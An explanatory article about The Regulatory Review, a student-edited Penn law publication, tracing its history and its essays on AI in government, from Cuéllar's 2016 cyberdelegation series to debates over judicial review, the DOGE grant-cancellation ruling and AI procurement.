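# The Regulatory Review and Its Coverage of Artificial Intelligence

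## How The Regulatory Review began and how students produce it

The Regulatory Review is a daily online publication that covers the rules government agencies write, the cases they decide and the ways they enforce the law. Students at the University of Pennsylvania's law school edit it and write a good part of it. Outside contributors write the rest, including law professors, practising lawyers, agency heads, judges and a few United States senators. The Penn Program on Regulation, a research and teaching program at the university, sponsors the publication. Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science who directs the program, founded the publication and is one of its faculty advisors. It was called RegBlog until 2017.

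The Regulatory Review has published essays on artificial intelligence alongside others on subjects such as pesticide labels, K-pop contracts and prison food. It has covered AI in government since at least 2016, when it ran a series by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court. Most of its AI essays have gone through the same student editing process and are roughly 1,000 words long. Both the editing and the length affected what their authors could argue.

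### From RegBlog to The Regulatory Review

The Regulatory Review began as RegBlog, using a blogging tool that came with the new software behind the Penn Program on Regulation's bare-bones website. Coglianese posted bits of regulatory news there from time to time, he recalled in *Ten Years of Regulatory Guidance* (2020), and a research assistant, Robert Jackel, wrote many of the earliest pieces. The first posts, still held in The Regulatory Review's *Penn Program on Regulation* archive, are short notices on subjects such as attempts in Congress to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from regulating greenhouse gases and a new book on the safety of imported products. In January 2010, The Faculty Lounge, a law professors' blog, ran a short post, *Welcome to the Blawgosphere*, that introduced RegBlog as a place to follow regulation around the world and exchange ideas about it.

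Jonathan Mincer, then a law student, proposed something much larger to Coglianese. In *The Student Side of RegBlog* (2016), Mincer wrote that the two debated for months how one project could both inform the public and teach practical skills to the students working on it. They recruited from the law school and Penn's other graduate schools and devised an organizational structure. According to Mincer's *Reflecting on a Decade of The Regulatory Review* (2020), the staff had been publishing its own writing for over a year when it opened a separate website on April 5, 2011, with its first three essays by outsiders. The law school's press release, reprinted on a legal blog as *New Resource on Regulatory Issues* (2011), put the staff at more than 20 graduate students and several alumni. After the launch, new work appeared every weekday, including during exams and holidays.

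Sources disagree about when *The Regulatory Review* began, and both 2009 and 2011 are defensible. The name and the sponsor go back to 2009, when it was a blog, while the student organization, the separate site and the weekday schedule date from 2011. The Penn Program on Regulation's *The Regulatory Review* page gives 2009. The law school announced a launch in April 2011, and the editors at first counted from then. The Regulatory Review (2013) celebrated a second birthday in April 2013, and a sixteen-part series marked the fifth in 2016. The editors later went back to the earlier start and celebrated the tenth anniversary in the autumn of 2020.

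In November 2013, RegBlog moved to its own web domain and adopted a new design. In *RegBlog's Next Chapter* (2013), Coglianese and James Hobbs, then editor-in-chief, counted more than 800 stories and essays and over a hundred outside contributors. They noted that commercial outlets had begun to cover regulation too. Bloomberg compiled news on government regulation, and the Washington newspaper The Hill ran its own blog. They maintained that RegBlog was still the only nonprofit, nonpartisan site of its kind.

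RegBlog became *The Regulatory Review* on April 5, 2017, six years to the day after the relaunch, under Kim Kirschenbaum, editor-in-chief in 2016–17. Coglianese had complained in 2016 that RegBlog was "not really a blog", since editors selected its essays and put them through several rounds of revision. In March 2017, Kirschenbaum and Coglianese told readers in *From RegBlog to The Regulatory Review* that a new name would better suit long-form essays and the effort behind them. In *Announcing The Regulatory Review* (2017), they wrote that the old name had never reflected the care with which the staff chose and prepared its essays, and that, amid worry about "fake news", they wanted readers to recognize a source of credible information. The new name also appears in the archive on material from before the change. The 2013 birthday post, for example, now has "The Regulatory Review" in its headline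 and "RegBlog" in the line beneath.

The staff has grown since Mincer's time. The Regulatory Review's *Staff* page lists 46 students. They are led by the board that succeeded the editors who graduated in May 2026, with Sean Lonergan as editor-in-chief and Grace Schuette as managing editor. The staff also includes executive editors, content editors, 25 associate editors and six writers, who work under them. Matthew Wiener now shares the role of faculty advisor with Coglianese. Output has also risen, from 337 essays in 2019–20, according to that year's editor-in-chief, Simone Hussussian, to 365 pieces in the year to May 2026, according to Coglianese in *Congratulating TRR's 2025-2026 Editorial Board* (2026).

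### From seminar paper to published essay

Many of the student essays start as coursework. Coglianese described the arrangement in *Teaching Regulatory Law Through Online Publishing* (2016), and the Penn Program on Regulation still advertises two courses that go with the publication. Under the 2016 arrangement, students enrol in Regulatory Law and Policy, a seminar that lasts a full academic year instead of the usual single semester. They read and criticize current scholarship and hear guest lectures from regulators. Coglianese divides the class into two groups that hand in short papers on alternating weeks. Students choose their own topics or take one that Coglianese or the editors have pitched. They can write up to 1,000 words and are supposed to write for busy readers who are not specialists.

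Coglianese then grades each paper and comments on it in detail, while the senior editors consider it for publication. The previous year's board chooses these editors, who are third-year students, from a field of applicants. They confer every week and invite the students who wrote the best papers to revise them. An invited student works through Coglianese's comments first, then through further drafts with one or more of the editors, who check the facts, correct the grammar and fix the structure. Coglianese reads every student essay that runs. Sarah Madigan, editor-in-chief in 2018–19, remembered checking every cited fact twice and then a third time. She was an insider writing for an anniversary, but her recollection fits the other accounts of how the staff works.

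For student work, the professor does the grading and students choose what to publish. These roles are not completely separate, because the professor trained the students who make the selections and also suggests topics.

The process for outsiders is simpler. The Regulatory Review's *Submissions* page invites essays of 750 to 1,000 words on any question of regulation, with hyperlinks instead of footnotes. Essays must be new and not under consideration elsewhere, and they may reply to earlier essays. Accepted authors can expect several rounds of revision and may later republish their essays elsewhere if they credit and link to the original. The *Contributor Submissions* form adds that editors decide the final title, which must be short and may not contain a colon. The editors promise quick decisions despite a high volume of submissions, but neither page gives an acceptance rate, so Coglianese's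 description of the process as highly selective is hard to check.

A thousand words leaves room for one claim and a few reasons. Readers who want the method behind a finding, or answers to lesser objections, have to follow the links. Coglianese sees the limit as a discipline because, in his view, students can write briefly about a complex rule only after they understand it thoroughly.

Coglianese recommends the model to other law teachers, but he wrote that its one drawback as a way of teaching may be that it is hard to copy. The instructor has to teach for a full year, meet with every student about a draft at least once a term, read everything the students publish, and be available when they encounter an unfamiliar regulatory issue. The students have to keep publishing daily through their own exams. This difficulty also matters for the publication's own future, because Coglianese does so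 much of the work he describes.

### What it publishes

By 2026, The Regulatory Review had a regular weekly schedule, as the dates in its index of posts show. It publishes essays on weekdays, along with a short news roundup called the Week in Review on Fridays. On Saturdays it publishes the Saturday Seminar, a survey of recent scholarship on one question, and every other Sunday it publishes a Spotlight, an interview with a practitioner or scholar.

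The weekday essays are of two main kinds. Outside contributors argue for a position under their own names. Students mostly report on a legal development or a single piece of scholarship. Their digests of scholarship present the scholar's opinion, not their own, and have subheadings like "Scholar argues that" or "Scholars examine". Among the editors who graduated in May 2026, for example, Anagha Vasudevarao summarized research on AI that is hard to understand and its dangers in criminal cases, and Sam Heavner summarized an argument about when producers should disclose generative AI in commercial art.

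A Series is a set of several essays on one theme, published over successive days with a common introduction. For its tenth anniversary, The Regulatory Review (2020) ran eight pieces in just over two weeks, starting with a lecture by Sally Katzen, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations. The law school's repository of Series includes one from 2022 on how agencies buy AI. Much longer papers go into a supplement, *The Regulatory Review In Depth*, which lawyers can cite by volume and page like a journal. The supplement has published a few dozen articles, at least three of them on AI or algorithms: Cuéllar on AI and the administrative state, Ellen Goodman on making algorithmic change equitable, and Jiawei Zhang on fallacies in AI policymaking.

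The Saturday Seminar is the newest of these formats whose starting dates are known. Hussussian's board created it in 2019–20 to extend publication to Saturdays, and it aims to present in writing what a reader might hear at a live seminar of experts. For example, The Regulatory Review's *Antitrust and Algorithmic Pricing* (July 12, 2025) covers software that sets prices in real time using data about customers and markets, and the fear that such software will help competing firms jointly keep prices high.

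The piece opens with the Sherman Act and the Clayton Act, which are both more than a century old and are still the main American statutes against monopoly and price-fixing. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce them. The FTC signalled in 2024 that it wanted to bring more cases against firms using algorithms to evade these laws. In 2025 the Justice Department argued in a pending lawsuit that firms could break the law by using algorithms to set benchmark prices and exchange pricing information. Authorities in the European Union and Britain have acknowledged a need to extend their bans on cartels to collusion by algorithm. Six summaries of scholarly work follow, each about a hundred words long.

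Two of them deal with collusion. Roman Inderst and Stefan Thomas consider firms that buy pricing advice from a shared service that uses nonpublic data. They treat this as explicit, illegal collusion, and would have each firm develop its own algorithm without pooling data. They also see a problem in showing that a cartel raised prices, because a regulator has to estimate what prices would have been without the cartel, and that estimate must now account for what pricing software can do on its own. Herbert Hovenkamp starts from the statutes, which apply to a "person", including corporations and associations. An algorithm is probably neither. People who use one for an illegal end remain liable, but Hovenkamp wants clearer guidance before algorithms can imitate a conspiracy without human involvement.

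Two other papers discuss predatory pricing, where a firm sells below cost until its rivals leave the market and then raises prices to recover the loss. Christopher Leslie argues that AI removes two obstacles that traditionally made this strategy seem irrational. Firms could not aim their low prices at their rivals' business, and they could not count on recovering their losses. With AI, a firm that can identify particular consumers can offer discounts only to them, lose less, and charge more later. Thomas Cheng and Julian Nowag reach a similar conclusion and extend it to rebates that shut out competitors and to product bundles tailored to individual customers. They recommend that regulators monitor markets continuously and change how they review mergers.

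The remaining two are more doubtful about what antitrust can do. Haggai Porat points out that charging people different prices is not in itself illegal and need not harm competition. Antitrust law protects competition and does not regulate high or unfair prices, so Porat would use it only where personalized pricing goes along with collusion, predation or some other abuse of market power. Edward Iacobucci goes further and argues that merger policy should become less strict as pricing software improves. If algorithms will produce anticompetitive results with or without a merger, blocking the merger achieves little, and Iacobucci would focus the law less on high prices and more on innovation and efficiency.

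Iacobucci's advice on mergers is hard to reconcile with Cheng and Nowag's, because they disagree about whether regulators can still change the outcome once the software is good enough. The student authors ask in their introduction whether the law should tighten or relax, but they do not compare the two papers or say which is more convincing. Each summary is only a hundred words, which leaves little room to do so. Readers get six positions and very little of the evidence for any of them, so the piece is much more useful as an overview of the literature than as a guide to who is right.

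### Range, readership and neutrality

The AI coverage is broad. The 2026 index includes health care essays on transparency rules for clinical AI and on algorithms that decide whether an insurer pays for treatment. Contributors and students have also written about the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against non-consensual intimate images, and about shopping agents, data centers and state laws declaring that AI has no legal personhood. Saturday Seminars have covered AI companions and "AI washing", or misleading corporate claims about AI. Mark Fagan discussed autonomous vehicles in a Spotlight, and an October 2025 student digest covered content moderation and the First Amendment. Editors' tags, which also cover older posts, include deepfakes, copyright registration, personalized pricing and suicide prediction. The writers are mostly lawyers, and they focus on which agency or court has authority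 over a system and how it should use that authority, with very little on how AI models work internally.

It is unclear how many people read *The Regulatory Review*. The publication reported an audience in 184 countries in April 2013, and the Penn Program on Regulation now puts the number at over 185. That count had little room to grow, and it doesn't show how many readers each country has. In *With the Close of This Chapter, a Final Story* (2017), Kirschenbaum claimed that the publication's followings had grown as much in one year as in the previous four combined, but gave no totals. The 2020 anniversary notice counted only the people who wrote for it over the first decade, nearly 400 outside experts and more than 400 student authors. All of these figures come from the publication itself.

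The editors have strongly emphasized neutrality. In 2017, Coglianese and Kirschenbaum named it as part of the mission, along with excellence and accessibility, and pointed to essays by the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and the Republican senator Mike Lee on regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the interests it is supposed to regulate. Neutrality here means that the publication is open to all sides, though it also holds views of its own. *Our Mission*, its current statement of values, includes the belief that regulation should advance public welfare and can further equity, which some of its conservative contributors might want to qualify.

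Coglianese also writes about AI for the publication he advises. In June 2023 he argued there that responsible use of AI tools could help antitrust regulators do their work better, and in March 2026 he warned officials about overly confident results from AI. He is thus a party to the debate over AI in government while he directs the sponsoring program, teaches the seminar and comments on the students' drafts. He does this openly, since his essays carry his name and the staff page lists his role. The Regulatory Review's *About Us* page has a disclaimer that opinions are the sole responsibility of their creators and do not necessarily represent those of the publication, the program, the law school or the university. The disclaimer makes clear who is responsible for an argument, but it does not cover which arguments the editors choose to print. The best way to check whether that choice is neutral,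 as the publication claims, is to look at the range of views in the essays.

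## The 2016 series on automated government and the debate that followed

Cuéllar's four-essay series, *Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative State*, ran on successive days in December 2016 and grew out of a lecture he gave at the Penn Program on Regulation's annual dinner. He had taught administrative law at Stanford and worked in the federal government before joining the California Supreme Court, and he later co-wrote *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a survey of federal agencies' use of AI. In the series, he asked what would happen to public reasoning if the administrative state, meaning government agencies as a whole, handed decisions to software. Five months after the series ran, Coglianese and a co-author replied that existing law was adequate. Contributors have returned to the dispute several times since, as the software has changed.

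### Why agencies would turn to machines

*Machines as Bureaucrats* (2016), the first essay of the Series, rested on a forecast that computing power and storage would get cheaper, surveillance would spread, software would become more flexible, and the limits of human officials would be harder to ignore. In the paper behind the lecture, Cuéllar asked readers to imagine "sleek black boxes" that could hold a conversation with an expert, as Ronald Bailey reported in *Robo-Bureaucrats* (2016) for the libertarian magazine Reason. Language models now routinely hold such conversations, which were a thought experiment in 2016.

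In *The Surprising Use of Automation by Regulatory Agencies* (2016), Cuéllar began with human error. Officials misjudge probabilities, have racial and gender biases, and miss patterns in data they know well. He thought it understandable that governments would want help, and described three federal agencies that already used automation.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must register pesticides before companies can sell them across state lines. The agency relied heavily on animal tests, which are slow and costly, but faced pressure to test more than 80,000 chemicals. After a 2007 National Academy of Sciences report called for more use of computers in toxicology, the EPA collected a large store of toxicity data for modelling and began work on a "virtual liver". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a drug application in which an algorithm rather than human specialists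 picked the statistical models for predicting how the drug would behave in different bodies. This reportedly took less than half the usual time, though Cuéllar's source was the developer's press release.

The Department of Veterans Affairs went furthest in replacing employees' judgment with software. Employees called raters used to decide a veteran's level of disability, from zero to 100 percent. From 2013, software calculated it using only the symptoms that the veteran reported on a questionnaire. Cuéllar's examples ranged from this kind of form-based calculation to a simulated organ, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

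He expected the trend to accelerate because contractors would push new products, lawyers would keep challenging arbitrary decisions, and civil society groups would ask for more predictable ones. Software might also do things no official could, such as predicting how criminal groups would adapt to new rules against money laundering.

### Four risks in cyberdelegation

Cuéllar used the term "cyberdelegation" for this reliance on computer programs to make government decisions. In *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* (2016), he described four sets of risks.

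First, someone has to tell the program what to maximize. People who agree that food should be safe at a reasonable cost may still disagree about how an agency should achieve it. Cuéllar gave the example of economic sanctions, where it is easy to say that the target country's behavior should change, but carrying out the sanctions involves political tradeoffs. An expert system, a program that applies specialists' coded knowledge, would make those tradeoffs implicitly through its method of analysis, and officials might never debate them.

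Automation could also remove habits of mind worth keeping. People tend to give one person's story more weight than aggregate statistics, and designers might treat this as a bias to screen out. Cuéllar suggested that this tendency may be part of empathy and of officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public. He argued that whether a mental shortcut is a defect depends on a society's goals.

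The third set of risks involves side effects, especially in cybersecurity. If the EPA collected data everywhere and let programs pick its enforcement targets, pollution might fall, but intruders could corrupt the regulatory process or exploit its weaknesses to damage industrial infrastructure. Cuéllar worried that officials would leave this danger out of their calculations because nobody had a good way to measure it.

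Finally, there might be less deliberation. Democratic government depends on people exchanging reasons that others can understand and reject. Cuéllar imagined a computer system that allocated scarce inspections among the plants handling imported food. Importers and consumers would probably mind that it could not give a carefully reasoned explanation for its choices.

He wanted agencies to face these problems early because automation is hard to undo. An agency that relied on software to assess specialized drugs might lose its own experts, and rehiring them would be expensive. Veterans Affairs already offered some evidence of how people adapt to a system. Bailey, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that raters overrode the software in less than 2 percent of the 1.4 million decisions they made in 2014. The software could not tell when veterans exaggerated, and it consistently awarded more than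 human raters had, so the low override rate may not mean it was usually right. Raters also had a good reason to leave mistakes alone, because every override went to a supervisor.

### What Cuéllar asked of courts and agencies

Cuéllar's last essay, *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy* (2016), offered some tentative remedies. The boldest was to adjust the presumption of regularity, under which courts presume that officials do their work properly and rarely ask who really decided. Courts have taken this approach since *Morgan v. United States*, a dispute over rates at the Kansas City stockyards in which the Supreme Court refused to probe how the Secretary of Agriculture had reached a decision. Cuéllar's proposed change was meant to make sure that officials had recognized the risks of relying on methods too complex for them to understand. He admitted that it would raise hard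 questions about how much internal evidence people suing an agency could demand.

He also wanted courts to check that an agency's published reasons match the method it actually uses. An agency might say that it freezes the assets of organizations that meet a threshold of suspicion based in statute, while its algorithm keeps redefining the threshold as new data comes in. He advised agencies to plan ahead, consult scholars and civil society, and experiment with ways of using AI that keep humans in the loop. This advice is rather loose because Cuéllar did not say how much a person must do to count as being in the loop. The Veterans Affairs raters, for example, were at least formally in the loop.

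### Coglianese and Lehr's reply

Coglianese and David Lehr, a research affiliate at the Penn Program on Regulation, published *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* on May 22, 2017. The essay summarizes their law review article *Regulating by Robot* (2017), in which they discuss Cuéllar's cyberdelegation by name. They considered algorithms that decide individual cases, such as claims for benefits, and algorithms that choose among possible rules. Both would use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data that best serve a goal its designers have set. Much of their legal argument depends on the objective function, which is the mathematical statement of that goal.

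Coglianese and Lehr assessed machine learning under four bodies of law. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can let agencies make rules only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the public interest. Coglianese and Lehr reasoned that an objective function must be intelligible enough, because it has to be precise for the software to work.

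The Supreme Court has been much harsher when Congress gives lawmaking power to private parties. Coglianese and Lehr expected courts to be more lenient with algorithms, because algorithms have no interests of their own and officials can reject their results or switch them off. They compared algorithms to measuring instruments. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC*, a court let the Federal Communications Commission rely on a private company's radio audience figures, since the commission still made the final decision.

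Due process requires the government to use fair procedures when it decides a person's case. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the demands on government resources. The private interest is the same whether a human or an algorithm decides, so an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes at lower cost should do well under this test.

Equal protection limits discrimination by government, but Coglianese and Lehr thought agencies could probably still include membership in a protected group, such as a racial group, as a variable, because this could make decisions more accurate and reduce their unequal effects. They added that the "black box" nature of machine learning would often keep courts from inferring that officials meant to discriminate, unless there was separate evidence of hostility.

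Lastly, agencies must give reasons for their decisions, and machine learning cannot show that regulating one thing reduces some harm. Coglianese and Lehr argued that officials could satisfy courts without proving causation, by showing that their choice best serves a well-constructed objective. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2018), they predicted that new techniques would make algorithms easier to explain.

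They did not think agencies could automate everything. An algorithm that chooses among rules needs a simulation of how the world would respond to each one. In the longer article, they noted that researchers had simulated how infectious patients move around a hospital. Regulators of complex financial products may not understand the causes well enough to do the same.

### Where the two accounts disagree

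Some of the conflict is only apparent. Cuéllar did not say that cyberdelegation was illegal. Coglianese and Lehr, who did not claim that everything legal was wise, urged officials to keep ways of engaging with the public empathically. In a 2021 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Coglianese called empathy a new challenge for administrative law, a concern close to one of Cuéllar's.

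Coglianese and Lehr disagree with Cuéllar about the objective function, which states an algorithm's goal. They think writing down the goal keeps officials in charge and meets the constitutional test, while Cuéllar thought this step could hide political choices among technical ones. Both views may be right, since a goal can be precise enough for a court and still be one the public would have rejected.

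The other real disagreement is about human control. Coglianese and Lehr were largely satisfied if officials could reject a result or shut the system down, in some cases only after the fact. Cuéllar wanted courts to examine how far officials actually engage with the software. The Veterans Affairs figures support his view, because the power to override is a weak safeguard when those who hold it have reasons not to use it.

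### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

By 2024, many policymakers wanted a legal right to have a person decide, which neither side had proposed. European data protection law already gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2022 the White House endorsed a human alternative "where appropriate". *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, reports that governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of the idea.

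Coglianese opposed it in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published on June 3, 2024. The essay admiringly reviews a 2020 article by Aziz Huq, a University of Chicago law professor, who compared machines with real officials instead of ideal ones. Huq answered the criticism that algorithms are opaque by noting that police stop people in the street, and the Supreme Court declines cases, without giving reasons. He attributed much of the bias in algorithms to earlier human decisions in the data, and argued that designers can in principle correct for it. In response to concerns about dignity, he suggested that a hurried, hostile official could be more humiliating than a machine. He concluded that people are owed a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it, though he allowed that humans might still do better at fundamental choices of value.

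Cuéllar's argument about empathy is much less persuasive if these officials show little of it. Coglianese had argued in 2017 that the law permits automated decisions. He now went further and suggested that people might one day demand a right to them.

His evidence that the public would welcome this is weak. He pointed to eBay, where customers who use its automated dispute tool are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. But frequent traders are more likely to have disputes, so the tool may not be why they return. Bailey had also noted in 2016 that people can leave a private service they dislike but cannot switch to another Department of Veterans Affairs.

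In the spring of 2025, Michael Karanicolas, a law professor at Dalhousie University, published *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*. The federal government had already started to automate in a hurry, and Elon Musk was claiming that AI could painlessly replace much of its workforce. Karanicolas predicted that the effort would fail. Agencies were losing a generation of expertise just as they needed people who could tell whether the new systems worked. Cuéllar had expected expertise to erode gradually as agencies came to depend on software, but in 2025 the layoffs came alongside the software or even before it.

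In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron had similarly argued that agencies justify their power by their expertise, and that automating it away undermines the case for having agencies at all. Karanicolas also warned that if a court found one AI-based enforcement action unlawful, the ruling could call into question years of enforcement that used the same system, so agencies should plan how to retire their tools. He pointed out that risk assessments work only if agencies carry them out in good faith. Coglianese's position has the same problem, since it relies on officials to test and audit the tools they use. But Karanicolas presented little evidence about how the new federal systems were performing, and he based his prediction mainly on their lack of safeguards.

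### How courts review decisions made with AI

The Administrative Procedure Act, the main federal statute on how agencies act, requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency supplies a record of the evidence it considered and an explanation of its choice, and the judge checks whether the evidence supports the explanation, not whether the agency chose the best policy. An agency loses if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible. Contributors to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, describe this as a duty to show one's work.

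AI makes the check harder because the judge sees the stated reasons and has to trust that they are connected to the decision. A language model can fluently explain a recommendation with reasons that did not produce it. Good prose used to be some evidence of effort because writing out the reasons for a rule took time, but another contributor to Notice & Comment observed that models can now produce it quickly, even on technical subjects. Eli Talbert, a data scientist and Army Reserve officer, also warned in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (2026) that when officials have to use a digital system, its design influences what goes into the record that courts later read.

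Coglianese addressed the problem in March 2026 in *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*. He asked ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its air quality standard for ozone, and it recommended lowering the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion. He wrote that the head of the EPA could not lawfully adopt that limit just because the chatbot recommended it. The agency would still have to review the health evidence, compare alternative limits and explain its choice.

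Coglianese treats validation, or proof that a tool does what the agency needs, as the legal test. An agency can validate a tool for a narrow, repeatable task by comparing its results with real outcomes or human decisions. If the tool is better, the agency may rely on it, and refusing to would almost certainly be arbitrary. But the EPA sets essentially one national standard per pollutant, so it has no series of past answers for comparison. Officials would have to validate the chatbot's answer by doing the analysis they already do. He acknowledged that language models can help draft documents and sort public comments, and *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) makes a fuller case that current models can already assist rulemaking.

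Coglianese supported his warning with examples of model errors, including a football result reported before kickoff. Such examples date quickly, but the argument about ozone would hold for a much more accurate model. It also limits the argument he and Lehr made in 2017, which defended systems whose designers state a goal in advance. An official who asks a chatbot for a policy has stated no such goal, so the 2017 argument doesn't cover the AI that officials can now use most easily. Bridget Dooling, another contributor to Notice & Comment, is more sceptical. She argues that AI cannot make policy decisions that involve values, and that putting a "human in the loop" falls well short of what agencies owe the public.

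Arvind Salem, a legal research intern at the Center for Progressive Reform, doubts that validation is enough. In *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, published on June 23, 2026, Salem argued that an agency cannot know which factors a model considered, so it cannot tell whether the agency has relied on a forbidden one. Buying AI from companies makes this worse, because licenses often keep the training data secret, and that data may include racist posts from social media.

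As with AI, courts cannot directly observe how officials reason, so they have settled for reviewing the procedures officials follow. Salem would not extend that compromise to AI. Courts accept it for people because agencies cannot avoid using them, and officials also swear an oath and work under transparency laws. But an official who uses a chatbot and signs the resulting decision is still bound by that oath and those laws.

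The disagreement with Coglianese is over whether good results can make up for not knowing the reasons for a decision. The Clean Air Act, for example, bars the EPA from considering cost when it sets air quality standards. If the agency relied on a model that took cost into account, it would break the law even if the model's advice were excellent, and a test of accuracy alone might not reveal the violation. Salem is less convincing in treating everything in the training data as a factor in the decision, since a model trained on racist posts may not use race to answer a question about ozone.

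Salem's own example is a hiring model Amazon built, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The company's staff caught this, which suggests that testing can expose an improper factor, but they then abandoned the project because they could not guarantee that no other bias remained.

A federal court in New York had considered a real case the month before. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, had used ChatGPT to help pick humanities grants to cancel for promoting diversity, equity and inclusion. On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon blocked the roughly $100 million in cuts, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this and called the chatbot the government's "chosen instrument",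 as PBS reported. Coglianese and Lehr had expected the opacity of algorithms to shield officials from some findings of discriminatory intent, but it did not do so in this case.

The ruling does not settle how arbitrariness review applies to AI. The plaintiffs argued that canceling grants en masse without considering each one was arbitrary and capricious, according to the court's opinion (Southern District of New York, 2026). But CBS News reported that the ruling rested on free speech, equal protection and a lack of statutory authority. The evidence was also unusually good. McMahon learned from depositions of two DOGE members that they had never told ChatGPT what they meant by diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Reader Supported News. Courts that follow *Morgan* seldom examine how officials reached a decision, and Cuéllar had suggested ten years earlier that automation might give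 them reason to.

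## Essays on how agencies buy and manage AI

An agency chooses its AI software long before a court reviews a decision made with it, and often buys from a company that keeps its methods secret. The Regulatory Review covered procurement, the process by which a government buys goods and services, in its series *Artificial Intelligence and Procurement* (2022). Twelve authors wrote the nine essays, which appeared between June 27 and July 11.

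Two of the essays were about using AI to improve government purchasing in general. In *Using AI to Reduce Performance Risk in U.S. Procurement* (2022), Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University's law school welcomed tools that help agencies check a contractor's record. In *Abdicated Judgment*, a later post for Notice & Comment, Tillipman sounded more cautious about tools that take on evaluations that a person is expected to make under procurement law. The other seven essays were about how governments should buy AI.

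### What the contributors wanted from buyers

Lavi Ben Dor, then a clerk to a federal appeals judge, and Coglianese opened the Series with *The Procurement Path to AI Governance* (2022), which builds on their longer article *Procurement as AI Governance* (2021). They described a Texas school district that used scores from a private company's algorithm to help decide which teachers to fire. The company refused to reveal how it calculated the scores, claiming trade secret protection. A federal court accepted that claim but let the teachers' due process case go to trial because the teachers had no way to check their scores.

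Ben Dor and Coglianese would address this problem by writing a limited waiver of trade secrecy into the contract, so that officials could look for errors and bias and the public could at least learn what data the algorithm uses and what results it produces. Governments already use their purchasing to favor veteran-owned businesses and greener suppliers. Ben Dor and Coglianese also hoped that large vendors would find it easier to build all their systems to the government's standard, including those they sell to private customers.

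In *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI* (2022), David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, proposed requirements for four stages of buying AI: planning, inviting bids, choosing a winner and carrying out the contract. A school district that wanted a system to score teachers, for example, would assess the risk of unfair dismissals before looking for a vendor, then ask bidders how outsiders could audit the scores. The order matters because federal agencies may judge bids only by criteria they announced in advance, so they cannot add an ethical requirement when choosing a winner. Rubenstein wrote that the risk assessments were partly meant to slow purchases down.

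Timothy Cooke, chief executive of the company ASI Government, thought more rules would discourage innovation. In *Procurement Officials Are Leading Federal AI Adoption* (2022), he argued that the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main body of federal purchasing rules, already keeps inventive companies away. He wanted contracting officers to use the flexibility they have. The Internal Revenue Service had a pilot program for buying "like a venture capitalist", with contracts of up to $7.5 million, and the Defense Department could use a special authority to buy outside the regulation, sometimes within 30 to 60 days. For the school district, this approach would mean trusting an experienced buyer to experiment. Cooke also wanted buyers to examine training data closely and consider whether a system's results can be explained. But his evidence is mostly about speed, and he gave no example of a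 flexible contract keeping out a biased system.

Ashley Casovan and Var Shankar of the Responsible AI Institute took a position between these two in *A Risk-Based Approach to AI Procurement* (2022). A buyer would rate each system as high, medium or low risk, and the rating would determine how much testing it gets, who must approve it and how often the buyer retests it. A system that helps decide who loses a job would presumably rate high, while one that schedules school buses could receive less scrutiny. They also suggested matching contract language to emerging standards, and they listed their own institute's certification program among those standards.

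Abigail Jacobs of the University of Michigan and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, asked what such a system measures. In *The Hidden Governance in AI* (2022), they discussed EVAAS, a commercial product that infers a teacher's quality from changes in students' test scores. They proposed measurement modeling, a method from the social sciences in which people write down the abstract concept they care about, state which data will stand in for it, and test whether the two match. For teacher quality, the district would ask several questions:

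- Does the score cover everything the district means by good teaching?
- Does it agree with other evidence, such as teaching awards?
- Is it stable? The writer Cathy O'Neil found a teacher whose score went from 6 to 96 out of 100 within a year.
- Does it pick up something else, such as a school's lack of money?
- Will using it change how people teach, for example by rewarding teaching to the test?

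Jacobs and Mulligan regard design choices in software as policy and think the public should have a say in them. For example, a vendor's engineer who picks a cutoff score is deciding how many good teachers a school district will wrongly mark as bad. Cuéllar had made a similar point about software goals in 2016, but Jacobs and Mulligan gave officials a way to find the hidden choices.

In *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022), Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez of the Future of Life Institute draws on a database of 634 "soft law" programs from 2001 to 2019. These are principles, guidelines and strategies that governments do not directly enforce. Gutierrez found 86 statements about procurement. About two-thirds suggested ways to improve the buying process, 27 percent mentioned protecting rights, and 17 percent aimed to speed up AI development. British guidelines, written with the World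 Economic Forum, advise agencies to keep testing a tool throughout its life and to avoid dependence on one vendor. Gutierrez saw growing interest in procurement, but only 44 of the programs, or about 7 percent, used the word.

### Whether a contract can secure responsible AI

Joshua Kroll, an assistant professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, doubted that any list of requirements would be enough. In *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase* (July 4, 2022), he argued that buyers can't specify and test safety and trustworthiness the way they can a product's functions. Exploiting a security flaw proves that it exists, but no test can prove that a program has none. Other fields achieve safety through ongoing staffing, training and maintenance. A smoke detector, for example, is of little use without an evacuation plan and a fire service.

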